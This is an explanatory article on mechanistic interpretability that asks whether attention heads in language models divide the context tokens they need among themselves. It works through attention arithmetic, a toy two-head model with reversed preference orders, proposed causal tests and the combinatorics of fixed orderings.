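# Whether attention heads in language models divide the tokens they need to read among themselves

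## What is an attention head, and what is being asked about it?

An attention head is a component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. Each head carries information from one place in a text to another, and a large model has dozens of heads working in parallel in each layer. When the next word depends on several earlier words at once, the heads might divide those words among themselves, so that each word reaches the prediction through some head. They might instead concentrate on the same few words and leave others unread. The question is which of these happens, and making it precise requires some formal definitions.

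### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every possible next token from the tokens it has received so far, which are called its context. Each token enters the model as a vector (a list of numbers) and passes through a stack of layers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes this process in terms of a residual stream, in which the vector at each position is a running total that each layer adds to. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts those scores into probabilities.

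Each layer consists of a multi-layer perceptron, which processes information within a single position, and attention, which moves information between positions (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*). So if the word "not" appeared twelve tokens ago and affects the prediction now, an attention head must have moved that information.

### What one head computes

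The token whose position receives the information is the destination token, and a token that supplies information is a source token. A destination token can be its own source, but in models that generate text, later tokens cannot be sources for it.

A head multiplies the destination token's vector by a learned matrix to get a query, and each source token's vector by another learned matrix to get a key. The dot product of query and key, which multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results, measures how well they match. Dividing by the square root of the head dimension, the number of coordinates in each query and key, gives the score. A function by the name of softmax then turns the scores into positive weights: it raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides by the total. Finally, the head computes a value vector for each source token, takes the weighted sum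 of the values, and multiplies by an output matrix to get something it can add to the residual stream. In symbols, for destination *i* and source *j*:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_m / \sqrt{d_h}\right)}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, v_j W_O$$

Here *q*, *k* and *v* are the query, key and value vectors, *d<sub>h</sub>* is the head dimension, *a* is the attention weight and *W<sub>O</sub>* is the output matrix. Researchers say that a head "attends to" or "reads" a token to mean that *a* is large for that token.

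Take an artificial context of three tokens, "seven five sum", after which the right continuation is "twelve". The destination is "sum", and the prediction depends on both numbers. Let the head dimension be 4, so that its square root is 2, and let the vectors be these:

| Source token | Key | Dot product with the query (2, 1, 0, 0) | Score | e to the score | Weight |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
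| seven | (2, 0, 1, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| five | (1, 0, 0, 3) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |
| sum | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |

Suppose the value and output matrices map "seven" to one unit along some direction of the residual stream, "five" to one unit along a different direction, and "sum" to zero. The head then adds 0.67 units along the "seven" direction and 0.24 units along the "five" direction, so information about the second number gets through, but weakly.

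The weights sum to one for every head at every destination, so one token's weight can rise only if the weight on other tokens falls. If the score of "five" rises from 1 to 2, the weights become 0.47, 0.47 and 0.06. "Five" gains 0.23, of which 0.20 comes from "seven" and 0.03 from "sum", although the scores of those two tokens did not change.

### What the heads of a layer compute together

Across heads there is no such budget. As Ferrando and colleagues write it, the output of a layer's attention is the plain sum of the outputs of its heads, and the model adds that sum to the residual stream:

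$$x_i^{\text{new}} = x_i + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \text{output}_i^{(h)}$$

(Most code joins the heads' results end to end and multiplies by one large output matrix. The result is the same.)

Suppose the "seven five sum" model has a second head with the two top scores swapped, so that it puts 0.67 on "five" and 0.24 on "seven", and that both heads write along the same directions. The sum of their outputs then carries 0.91 of each number. If the second head were instead a copy of the first, the sum would carry about 1.3 of "seven" and 0.5 of "five". The formula allows both arrangements, and it also allows every head in a layer to put all its weight on the same token.

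The heads in a layer all compute their attention weights at the same time from the same residual stream, so which token one head attends to cannot depend on which token another head in that layer attends to. If they do divide the tokens, training must have built that division into their matrices. Heads in later layers can be influenced by earlier heads, because the vectors they start from already contain those heads' outputs.

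Designers do not build a division among heads into the model. In an explanation of multi-head attention, Sebastian Raschka points out that heads have no fixed jobs such as syntax or long-range reference. Such patterns may emerge in training, but this is not guaranteed, and some heads can turn out partly redundant.

### The two circuits of a head, and its width

A head's query and key matrices always act together, and their product, the QK circuit, determines where the head attends. Its value and output matrices likewise combine into the OV circuit, which determines what the head copies from the tokens it attends to. The QK circuit takes in both the source and the destination, while the OV circuit takes in only the source. A head therefore copies the same thing from a given source vector whatever the destination is, and only the amount varies.

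Both circuits pass through a bottleneck because the heads of a layer normally split a fixed width between them. In Raschka's example, the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates and the layer has 32 heads, so each head has a dimension of 128 and can copy at most 128 independent directions out of 4,096. Doubling the number of heads at the same width would halve that limit, so adding more separate attention patterns reduces how much each head can carry.

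In many newer models, heads share keys and values to save memory. While generating text, a model stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and this store grows large. Grouped-query attention shrinks it by having each group of heads share one set of keys and values, and multi-query attention uses a single set for the whole layer. The heads in a group keep their own queries, so they can still put their weight on different tokens. But because they match those queries against the same keys, any division of tokens within a group has to come from the queries alone.

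### Attention sinks

A head's attention weights must sum to one, so it has to attend to something even when no token in the context matches its QK circuit well. In trained models, the weight then often goes to the first token of the text (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

A sink can work as an off switch for a head. Suppose the first token is the sink and scores 8, while a hundred other tokens score 0. The first token then takes 97 per cent of the weight. If the OV circuit copies almost nothing from that token, the head contributes almost nothing until another token matches the query. If one of the hundred does match and scores 12, it takes 98 per cent of the weight and the sink's share drops to about 2 per cent.

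This makes attention weights an unreliable guide to what a model uses. Two heads that both attend mostly to the first token seem to be reading the same thing, when neither is retrieving any information. More generally, Ferrando and colleagues point out that weights alone leave out the size of the vectors they multiply. A safer test is to remove a token and see whether the probability of the answer changes. A token therefore counts as needed if removing or altering it changes the prediction, whatever weight any head gives it.

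### Where the conjecture came from

The idea that heads divide needed tokens among themselves goes back to Greenspan and Wynroe's post *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* (2023). They trained a very small model with one layer and two heads on a puzzle whose answer depends on two tokens. Each head developed a preference order, which is a fixed ranking of the tokens, and attended to the highest-ranked token present. The two rankings generally ran in opposite directions, so whichever two tokens appeared, each had a head reading it. Greenspan and Wynroe thought it plausible that real models do something similar, "albeit much less crisply". Jermyn, Olah and Conerly, of the AI company Anthropic, cite this work in *Further investigation of attention superposition*, a note on how heads might jointly represent more patterns than there are heads.

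The fuller statement came later, in a discussion under the post, where a critic objected to the word "superposition". *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* (Chan, 2024) uses the term for a network that represents more features than it has neurons or heads by packing them into nearly perpendicular directions. The critic pointed to Chan's distinction, so the exchange dates from 2024 or later. The critic argued that the toy model was not in superposition in this sense and that a single head could have solved the puzzle. One of the two authors conceded most of this and admitted to being much less impressed by the work in retrospect.

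After retreating on nearly everything else, the author stood by the reversed rankings. If several tokens all need attention, the author argued in the reply, it would be a waste for several heads to read one of them while others go unread, so the QK circuits may end up sharing the tokens "in a mutually exclusive/exhaustive way". The toy model was an extreme case, but the author thought that large language models probably have something like it, because language so often requires attending to a lot of different context at once. This is a stronger claim than the one in the post.

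### Three claims in one remark

The remark combines a premise about language, a claim about a mechanism inside the layer, and an extrapolation from two heads to many. Each could be true while the others are false.

The premise is that predicting text often depends on many context tokens at the same time. This is partly a fact about text, and one could investigate it without examining a model's internals. Even if it is true, heads need not divide the tokens among themselves. One head can read two tokens, as the weights of 0.47 and 0.47 showed. An earlier layer can also gather information from several tokens into one position, so that a later head needs to read only that position. The premise therefore favors spreading the reading across heads only if the tokens are needed at the same layer and the same destination.

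The mechanism is that training shapes the QK circuits so that heads cover the needed tokens (exhaustive) and avoid doubling up on them (exclusive). Training directly favors coverage because it adjusts a model to reduce prediction errors, and a needed token that no head reads causes errors. Doubling up causes errors only when it leaves another needed token unread, which always happens with two heads and two needed tokens. If there are more heads than needed tokens, duplication may add very little error.

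The conjecture requires that when one head attends to a token, another head becomes less likely to attend to it. The expected pattern is also described as mutual information between QK circuits, meaning that knowing where one head attends would help to predict where another does. Mutual information alone doesn't show that heads divide the tokens, because two identical heads have as much of it as two heads can have, yet they attend to the same tokens.

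Two heads are a special case, even in theory. If they rank the tokens in opposite orders, they will pick different tokens from any pair, however long the list is. With three heads and three needed tokens, the rankings ADBC, BDAC and CDAB work if there are only four candidate tokens, A to D. Whichever three tokens appear, each head ranks a different one highest.

With five candidates, no three rankings can make the heads read different tokens every time. The heads must have different top-ranked tokens, say A for head 1, B for head 2 and C for head 3, because two heads with the same top-ranked token would both read it whenever it appeared. Head 1 reads A whenever A is present, so the other heads must never read it, and A must be in one of the last two places in their rankings. The same goes for B and C, which leaves D and E in second and third place for all three heads. When A, D and E appear,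 heads 2 and 3 must read D and E between them, so they must rank those two in opposite orders. For the same reason, heads 1 and 3 must rank them in opposite orders when B, D and E appear, and so must heads 1 and 2 when C, D and E appear. All three heads would therefore need different orders for D and E, but only two orders are possible.

Real models have vocabularies of tens of thousands of tokens, so their heads cannot just use the toy model's method with a few more rankings added. But unlike in the toy model, the score a head gives a token can vary with the destination and with what earlier layers wrote, and there are many more heads. Greenspan and Wynroe acknowledged that larger models might need more complicated arrangements, and suggested searching real models for pairs of heads with inverted rankings. Spare heads make coverage easier, but they also weaken the case for exclusivity, because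 a layer with 32 heads has enough for six to read each of five needed tokens.

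## What would count as heads dividing the tokens?

The claim concerns one layer and one destination token at a time. The needed tokens are those the prediction depends on. The division is exhaustive if every needed token is read by at least one head. It is exclusive if fewer heads read the same needed token than would if each head read independently of the others. One prediction is enough to check exhaustiveness, but checking exclusivity takes many predictions because it requires a comparison with chance.

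A layer can have either property without the other. Suppose a layer has four heads and two needed tokens, and three heads read "seven" while one reads "five". Both tokens are read, but three pairs of heads share a token, which is as many as random choices would produce on average. If three heads instead read three different tokens out of five needed ones, no two heads share a token, but two tokens go unread.

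Reading a token also has to mean more than having access to it. *CoWindow Attention* (2026) describes a design in which each group of heads can see only some stretches of the context, arranged so that the groups together can see all of it. In an ordinary layer every head can see every earlier token, so the heads have access to all of those tokens whether or not they use them.

### Different jobs, same token

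Heads that specialise by function are much easier to find than heads that divide the tokens. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) identified three kinds of head in translation models: some read an adjacent token, some follow a grammatical relation, and some read the rarest token in the sentence. But if the previous token is also the rarest, a head that reads the previous token and a head that reads the rarest token will both read it.

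*Summing Up The Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2023) found something similar in a larger model, Pythia-2.8b. Given prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", a set of heads read the subject of the sentence, and each retrieved its own category of facts. For players, one head in layer 22 retrieves "basketball" but no other sport, while one in layer 17 retrieves countries, currencies and cities. These heads have different jobs but read the same source. Conversely, two heads that both copy names have the same job, but they divide the tokens if one reads the first name and the other reads the second.

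Differences in what heads write are therefore weak evidence that they divide the tokens. *HydraHead* (2026) compared the outputs of heads within each layer of the model Qwen3-1.7B, and in most layers at least one pair wrote nearly perpendicular vectors. Two heads with different OV circuits would write such vectors even if they read the same token.

A head's job on one kind of text also doesn't determine what it reads on another. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes a head in Claude Haiku 3.5 that links the two parts of a year, the pieces of a long word, and consecutive line breaks. Researchers therefore have to establish which tokens a head reads for each prediction.

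### Two heads and two needed tokens

Suppose that, across many texts, each of two heads reads needed token A half the time and needed token B the other half.

| How the heads choose | Head 1 reads A | Head 2 reads A | Both tokens read |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independently | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Same preference | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Reversed preferences | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Studied alone, each head looks identical in all three rows. The difference is entirely in the dependence between their choices. If *ρ* is the correlation between the two choices, which runs from −1 (always different) to 1 (always the same), then

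$$P(\text{both tokens read}) = \frac{1 - \rho}{2}$$

The reversed preference orders in *An OV-Coherent Toy Model of Attention Head Superposition* correspond to *ρ* = −1.

The formula works only if the heads' choices vary. If head 1 always reads the earlier of the two tokens and head 2 always reads the later one, both tokens are read every time, but the correlation is undefined because neither head's choice changes. These heads still divide the tokens, in a fixed way, which will matter for the choice of baseline.

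### Many heads

With more heads, chance alone covers more. Suppose each of *H* heads picks one of *k* needed tokens at random. All the heads miss a particular token with probability (1 − 1/*k*)<sup>*H*</sup>. Adding this up over the *k* tokens counts the cases with two missed tokens twice, so one has to subtract those, add back the cases with three, and so on. The result is the inclusion-exclusion formula:

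$$P(\text{all } k \text{ read}) = \sum_{j=0}^{k} (-1)^j \binom{k}{j}\left(1 - \frac{j}{k}\right)^H$$

For doubling up, there are *H*(*H* − 1)/2 pairs of heads, and each pair picks the same token with probability 1/*k*. With four needed tokens:

| Heads | Chance that all four tokens have a reader | Average number of pairs sharing a token | Fewest pairs possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 9% | 1.5 | 0 |
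| 8 | 62% | 7 | 4 |
| 16 | 96% | 30 | 24 |
| 32 | 99.96% | 124 | 112 |

Finding that a layer of 32 heads covers all four needed tokens would show almost nothing if every head read one of those four at random. But many heads will be idle or doing something else. If each head has a one-in-four chance of reading any needed token, 32 heads will cover all four by chance only about 57 per cent of the time, and full coverage on every prediction would be a real finding. The chance baseline depends on how many heads take part, so that number has to be measured.

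Doubling up is the more informative quantity in a wide layer, but its signal is small. Even if 32 heads share four tokens perfectly evenly, the number of pairs of heads reading the same token is only 12 below the random average, and on a single prediction that number has a random variation of about 10 (one standard deviation). Averaged over a hundred separate predictions, the same shortfall would be about twelve times the random variation.

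To tell whether heads divide the tokens, we need a baseline for how often they would pick different tokens by chance. In *Self-attention vector output similarities reveal how machines pay attention*, Halevi, Tzach and colleagues (2025) studied the 12 heads of a layer in BERT, an older model that reads a whole text at once, on texts of 128 tokens. For each head, they looked for pairs of tokens with similar output vectors. The strongest pairs tended to involve one common token, usually a different one for each head. They concluded that the attention mechanism tends to assign each head its own token. But 12 heads choosing among 128 tokens at random would pick about 11.5 different tokens on average. Real heads don't choose evenly among all tokens, so a proper baseline would be lower, and without it we can't tell whether the result is meaningful.

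### A test for a real model

A test of the conjecture would have four steps:

1. Alter the tokens of the context and keep those that change the prediction.
2. For each head in a layer, measure how much of each needed token's information reaches the prediction through that head.
3. Count the unread tokens and the pairs of heads that share one, and compare both counts with a shuffled baseline.
4. Disable a head and check whether the prediction stops depending on the token it was reading.

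The first step is fairly standard, but how the token is changed matters. Swapping "seven" for "three" keeps the sentence intact, while deleting "seven" might change the prediction just by making the text odd. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) replaced articles, prepositions and punctuation with line breaks, and they note that a line break can carry meaning for a model.

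Altering one token at a time also misses duplicates. If a name appears twice, the model may do fine if either occurrence is removed but not if both are. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) describes a method that avoids this problem by removing random subsets of the context, then fitting a score to each part so that the scores add up to the observed effects. Both copies of the name would then get some credit.

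### Do attention weights show what a model uses?

The easiest way to do the second step would be to look up the attention weights, but researchers have argued since 2019 about whether this is legitimate.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) mostly studied classifiers with a single attention mechanism on top of a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that processes a text word by word in both directions. They compared each word's attention weight with the change in the output when they removed the word. On a set of movie reviews, the rank correlation was only about 0.3, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also looked for different weights that would give the same output. For one negative review, they could shift the attention from "waste" to "was" without changing the output. They argued that if two such different patterns give the same output, neither can explain it.

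Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the weak correlations but not the argument from alternative weights. A trained model computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the model. Jain and Wallace had instead set the weights by hand, separately for each text, which did not show that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation does not rule out the first.

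Wiegreffe and Pinter also found that some of the tasks barely needed attention. On one set of news articles, a model forced to weight all words equally scored 0.960, compared with 0.964 for a model with learned weights. They then trained models to produce deviant weights and gave both the ordinary and the deviant weights to a simpler network that saw each word in isolation. On the movie reviews, this network scored 0.905 with the ordinary weights and 0.700 with the deviant ones, which suggests that the ordinary weights track something about the words. On a set of medical records, though, the network did equally well with either.

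*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) takes a third position, that the dispute is largely unnecessary. If the aim is to find out which input tokens mattered, saliency methods are designed to measure that, so there is little reason to prefer attention.

Later work on language models has gone against raw weights, though not against attention as a source of evidence. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, ranked tokens by several measures in four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and removed the top-ranked ones. Raw attention weight was the worst guide to which removals would hurt. The best was a product of three factors:

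$$c_{ij} = a_{ij} \cdot \frac{\lVert \tilde v_j \rVert}{\lVert o_i \rVert} \cdot \cos(o_i, \tilde v_j)$$

Here *ṽ<sub>j</sub>* is what the head would copy from token *j* at full attention, and *o<sub>i</sub>* is the output of the whole layer. A token's contribution is small if its vector is short and negative if its vector points against the output.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues come closest to defending attention. In at least some models, averaging the weights over all heads poorly predicted the effect of removing a passage. But when they learned a coefficient for each head, the weighted sum predicted the effects about as well as methods that remove many passages for every new example. Attention weights therefore do contain the information, but extracting it requires knowing how much each head should count.

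Dangal and Shakya changed the weights of trained language models to raise the scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation in every head, which increased attention to those tokens by 16 to 24 per cent. Predictions in GPT-2 and a small Llama model hardly changed, and in a third model the gains and losses roughly cancelled. This is limited evidence, because they confirmed the increase only for tokens five places back, while the null results concern distances of 40 to 90 places. Because they changed every head at once, the results also can't show what any particular head was using.

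In the proposed test, a large attention weight only makes a head a candidate reader of a token, because attention weight and causal effect can differ greatly. *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026) reports that, in a small transformer trained on a number theory problem, the input with the largest causal effect received almost no attention, and one of the two most attended inputs was not among the ten with the largest effects.

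A better measure starts from the head's actual output. Since that output is a sum over source tokens, Chughtai and colleagues split it up and asked how much each part raises the score of the correct answer. If *u* is the vector that the model uses to score the answer token, then head *h* contributes, from source *j*,

$$a^{(h)}_{ij}\, v^{(h)}_j W^{(h)}_O \cdot u$$

apart from a normalization step. They classed a head as reading the subject if its contribution from there was on average more than ten times its contribution from the words stating the relation. This captures only what the head adds directly to the answer. Kamath and colleagues compute a similar quantity, the "head loading", for what a head carries from a feature at one position to a feature at another in the next layer, so it also covers information that later layers go on to process.

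### Information that has already moved

Both measures assign a contribution to the position a head reads from, but the information at that position may have come from another token. Chughtai and colleagues warn that their split could mislead in longer contexts for this reason.

Luger and colleagues traced a case in which a head attended strongly from "Ivory", in "Ivory Coast", to the word "a" in "we've had a real laugh". The text was about a trip to Zambia, and an earlier head had read the name of a Zambian charity and written a Zambia feature at the position of "a". The later head was comparing the two countries. When Luger and colleagues replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. Someone who recorded only positions would wrongly conclude that this head reads an irrelevant word.

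The same problem probably explains part of what Jain and Wallace found. In a BiLSTM, the vector at each word holds information about its neighbors, so moving attention to another word may lose little information. When they switched to an encoder in which each vector holds only its own word, the correlation between attention and a gradient-based measure of importance rose from 0.37 to about 0.65 on the movie reviews.

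One way to deal with this is to trace the information each head carries. We can run the model on "seven five sum" and on "three five sum", saving the value vectors that each head computes at every position in the second run. We then repeat the first run, replacing one head's value vectors with the saved ones. If the prediction changes, that head was carrying information about "seven", whichever position it read it from. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) gives an approximation that needs less compute, which estimates the effect of such a swap for each link between two positions.

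### Choosing the baseline

Comparing whole attention patterns would make heads look more alike than they are, because heads tend to share a preference for sinks and recent tokens. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, surveyed all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on passages from novels. About 60 per cent of all attention went to sinks, and about half of the rest went to the destination token itself and the 64 tokens before it. *ProxyAttn* (2025) measures the share of one head's attention that falls on another head's top 1,024 tokens. Such a measure will include this shared attention unless one removes it first. Counting only needed tokens removes the sinks, but not the general preference for recent tokens, since some needed tokens are recent.

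Shuffling controls for each head's own preferences, including any bias toward recent tokens. The test takes many texts with the needed tokens in the same positions, then pairs the position head 1 reads in one text with the position head 2 reads in another. This preserves how often each head reads each position but removes any coordination between the heads on a particular text. If the real heads read the same position less often than the shuffled ones, the position one head reads depends on the position the other reads, in the way the conjecture requires.

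However, shuffling can't detect heads that divide tokens by a fixed rule, such as one always reading two places back and the other one place back, because they look the same after shuffling as before. Their division shows up only against the cruder baseline of uniform random choice, or when the experimenter varies the positions of the needed tokens and finds that the heads no longer cover them all. Reporting both baselines seems sensible, because fixed rules and context-dependent coordination are different mechanisms, and the remark about QK circuits sharing out tokens could describe either.

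### Disabling a head

The last step checks whether the model's answer depends on the apparent division. If only head 1 reads "seven", then after head 1 is disabled, changing "seven" to "three" should no longer affect the answer, but changing "five" still should. This test is more specific than checking whether disabling the head makes the answer worse, which could happen for many reasons.

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes two common ways to disable a head, which are to set its output to zero or to replace it with the head's average output over a dataset. Using the average is usually safer, because the later layers may never have encountered a zero there in training. Kadem and Zheng also point out that if two heads perform the same function, removing either one has little effect but removing both has a large one. Experimenters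 therefore have to disable heads in pairs as well as individually.

Backup heads, which start to supply information when another head fails, are harder to handle. They must be in later layers than the head they replace. Kamath and colleagues seem to have encountered this effect in Claude 3.5 Haiku. To stop the model from repeating a name, they had to intervene on roughly 3 to 10 per cent of all heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many interventions to get the same effect.

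The test would therefore include freezing the later heads' attention patterns. If "seven" still affects the answer with those patterns frozen, some other head was already carrying it. If "seven" affects the answer only when the later heads are free to respond, head 1 was normally the only head reading it, and the later heads could take over.

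## Do heads divide the tokens in a small model built to require it?

Greenspan and Wynroe designed a puzzle whose answer depends on two context tokens at once. The inputs are sequences of whole numbers from 0 to 11. In the sequences with a learnable pattern, the last token is 0, exactly two of the earlier tokens are signal tokens (1 to 4), and the others are noise (5 to 11). The correct next token depends only on which two signal tokens are present, in either order. For example, a 1 and a 4 might always lead to 3. Since the same number can appear twice, there are ten possible pairs: six mixed pairs, such as 1 and 4, and four doubles, such as 3 and 3. Each pair has its own answer. They also included sequences of pure noise.

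The model has one attention layer with two heads of dimension 5, and no multi-layer perceptron. The final 0 is the destination token, so all information about the signal tokens has to reach that position through the two heads. The trained model solved the puzzle with perfect accuracy.

The destination token is always 0, position is irrelevant to the answer, and no earlier layer alters the vectors. Each head can therefore give a signal token the same score in every sequence, so we would expect each head to have a fixed ranking. Training determines which tokens rank highest and how far apart their scores are. Two signal tokens with equal scores split their combined weight evenly, but if their scores differ by 5, the higher-scoring one gets over 99 per cent of it.

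### What the two heads learned

In the model that Greenspan and Wynroe describe in detail, head 1 ranked the signal tokens 2, 3, 4, 1 and head 2 ranked them 1, 4, 3, 2. Both put nearly all their weight on the highest-ranked token present. The six mixed pairs come out like this:

| Signal tokens present | Head 1 reads | Head 2 reads |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 and 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 4 | 1 |
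| 2 and 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | 4 |

In every row, the heads together read all the signal tokens, and no two heads read the same one. With a double, both heads read the same number because there is no other signal token.

If each head reads only one token, the two heads can get this result only by ranking the tokens in exactly opposite orders. If both ranked 3 above 4, neither would read the 4 when those two appeared together, and the same goes for every other pair. Greenspan and Wynroe don't say how many training runs they did, but one of them later wrote that the orders were inverted in almost all of their tests. This would be very unlikely by chance, since only one of the 24 possible orders for head 2 is the reverse of head 1's.

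### What a head's choice reveals about the rest of the context

A head's OV circuit writes the same thing for a 4 whatever else is in the context. But head 1 only reads a 4 when there is no 2 or 3, because it ranks both of those higher. Whenever it reads a 4, the other signal token must be a 1 or another 4, so its OV circuit can raise the answers for those two pairs and leave the others alone. Applying this elimination to every token gives:

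| Token read | Pairs whose answers head 1 raises | Pairs whose answers head 2 raises |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1-1 | 1-1, 1-2, 1-3, 1-4 |
| 2 | 2-2, 1-2, 2-3, 2-4 | 2-2 |
| 3 | 3-3, 1-3, 3-4 | 3-3, 2-3 |
| 4 | 4-4, 1-4 | 4-4, 2-4, 3-4 |

A head raises four answers when it reads its top-ranked token, which gives no information about the other signal token, but only one when it reads its bottom-ranked token, because that rules out everything else.

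In the sequence 7, 4, 10, 3, 0, head 1 reads the 3 and raises the scores of the answers for 3-3, 1-3 and 3-4. Head 2 reads the 4 and raises the scores of those for 4-4, 2-4 and 3-4. The answer for 3-4 scores highest because it is the only one that both heads raise.

The trained model was somewhat messier. The critic who examined it in the discussion under the post noted that each head also gave a little weight to the lower-ranked signal token. In this sequence, head 1's weight on the 4 slightly raised the answers for 4-4 and 1-4, and head 2's weight on the 3 slightly raised those for 3-3 and 2-3. The answer for 3-4 was still the only one that both heads raised strongly. Head 1 was less tidy than head 2. For example, when it read a 1, it also slightly raised some answers unrelated to 1.

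The model could identify mixed pairs without elimination. If head 1 raised all four answers involving a 3 and head 2 raised all four involving a 4, 3-4 would be the only answer both heads raised. Elimination matters for the doubles, which make up a quarter of the signal sequences. When the context contains two 3s, both heads read a 3, and without elimination both would raise the same four answers equally. With elimination, head 1 raises 3-3, 1-3 and 3-4, head 2 raises 3-3 and 2-3, and 3-3 is the only answer both raise. The heads could also break the tie by raising doubles more strongly than mixed pairs, so elimination is one of several solutions.

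Elimination also makes it harder to tell which tokens a head gets its information from. If the 3 in the example changes to a 1, head 2 stops reading the 4 and reads the 1 instead. Its output therefore depends on both signal tokens, even though it reads only one at a time. An experimenter who swapped value vectors but kept the attention weights fixed would miss this dependence, because the information is in which token the head reads. In a real model, one would have to measure a token's effect on a head's attention separately from the effect of what the head copies.

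### Why the orders come out reversed

The author's explanation was that it would be a waste for two heads to read one token while another goes unread. If both heads used the order 2, 3, 4, 1 and read only one token each, they would always read the same number, and the model would have to guess the other. The two signal tokens are drawn independently, so there are 16 equally likely combinations. Each pair of different numbers accounts for two of them, and each pair of identical numbers for one. The best guess after reading a 2 is right in two of the 16 cases, and the same is true for a 3 or a 4. After reading a 1, the other number must also be 1, which adds one more case. The model could be right in at most 7 of 16 cases, or 44 per cent.

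A nearly reversed order does much better. If head 2 ranked the tokens 1, 4, 2, 3, both heads would read the 2 when a 2 and a 3 appeared, and the model could not distinguish that pair from a double 2. By always choosing the more common of the two, it could be right in 15 of 16 cases, or 94 per cent. Full reversal removes the remaining errors, so training favours completing it.

However, this explains only why reversal works better than other arrangements in which each head reads one token. A single head with a dimension of at least 4 can solve the puzzle by reading both signal tokens at once. Greenspan and Wynroe still found reversed orders when they gave the model two heads of that size. Training therefore led to a division of tokens even when the puzzle didn't require one, which is the experiment's best evidence for the conjecture.

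The critic instead proposed that the limited head dimension adds errors to what each head writes, and that the heads take opposite orders so that these errors cancel. If so, the reversed orders would be a side effect of narrow heads and little evidence about coverage. But four signal tokens can take up at most four dimensions, and these heads had five, so the limit should matter only if the noise tokens take up some of the space. The critic's explanation therefore seems weaker for this model than for one with a head dimension of 1 or 2.

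Elimination may be part of the reason too. Suppose both heads split their attention evenly between the two signal tokens, and each token raises the answers for its mixed pairs by 1 and the answer for its double by *d*. If the heads only ever raise answers, then adding up both heads gives these leads over the closest rival:

$$\text{mixed pair: } 2 - d, \qquad \text{double: } 2d - 2$$

The best compromise is *d* = 4/3, which gives a lead of 2/3 in both cases. With reversed orders and elimination, each head raises every answer on its list by 1, and the correct answer always leads by 1. So for weights of about the same size, reversed orders separate the answers more clearly. This would explain why training tends to produce them rather than splitting, although nobody has tested whether it is the cause.

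### Exceptions and omissions

In some of Greenspan and Wynroe's models, the heads split their attention, both reading the same signal tokens to different degrees. They saw this only when the head dimension was below 3, and they found those solutions much harder to interpret. At a head dimension of 1, each head can only write a multiple of one fixed pattern, yet two such heads solved the puzzle perfectly. The author later said that this case did rely on a hierarchy of preferences. Narrow heads therefore don't always split their attention, but clean token division may depend on a large enough head dimension.

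The experiment did not vary how often signal tokens appear or how much each one matters. Every signal sequence in the puzzle has two equally important signal tokens, while a sentence may depend on one earlier word or on ten. If one signal token had carried most of the information, the model might have done better with both heads ranking it first, which would be simple to test.

Greenspan and Wynroe also did not look for reversed orders in a real language model. They had planned to study heads that copy names in one, but decided the task was an awkward middle ground and used the toy model instead. They remarked that real heads also tend to read one token at a time, but this was an impression and they did not measure it.

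### Three needed tokens

Reversal has no obvious equivalent for three heads. Three fixed orders can still cover every set of three from four candidates, but not from five. *Posets and Planar Graphs* (Felsner and Trotter, 2005) gives a short proof of this limit and shows that a fourth order is enough for five candidates.

The failure can be small, though. Felsner and Trotter also list three orders that almost work:

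| Head | Order |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1, 4, 5, 3, 2 |
| 2 | 2, 4, 5, 3, 1 |
| 3 | 3, 5, 4, 2, 1 |

These orders cover nine of the ten possible sets of three. The exception is 3, 4 and 5, where the first two heads both read the 4 and no head reads the 5. Three heads choosing at random would cover a given set only 22 per cent of the time. Since training reduces average error, a model could get most of the benefit of token division from orders that sometimes fail.

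### How many heads would fixed orders need?

With a few extra heads, fixed orders are more feasible for a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens than that result suggests. Mathematicians have studied the same problem since 1950, asking how many orderings of a list are needed so that, in every set of *k* items, each item comes first in at least one ordering. If the orderings are heads and the items are tokens, this is the condition for exhaustive token division with *k* needed tokens.

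For three needed tokens, Hosten and Morris (1999), in *The order dimension of the complete graph*, found the exact limit by linking it to a different counting problem. Pawelski and Szepietowski (2025), in *Counting Self-Dual Monotone Boolean Functions*, list the known values for that problem, which give:

| Heads with fixed orders | Most candidates for which the heads can read any three |
| --- | --- |
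| 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 12 |
| 5 | 81 |
| 6 | 2,646 |
| 7 | 1,422,564 |
| 8 | 229,809,982,112 |

Seven heads would therefore be enough to read any three tokens in any current language model's vocabulary. Seven random orders would cover a given set of three about 83 per cent of the time.

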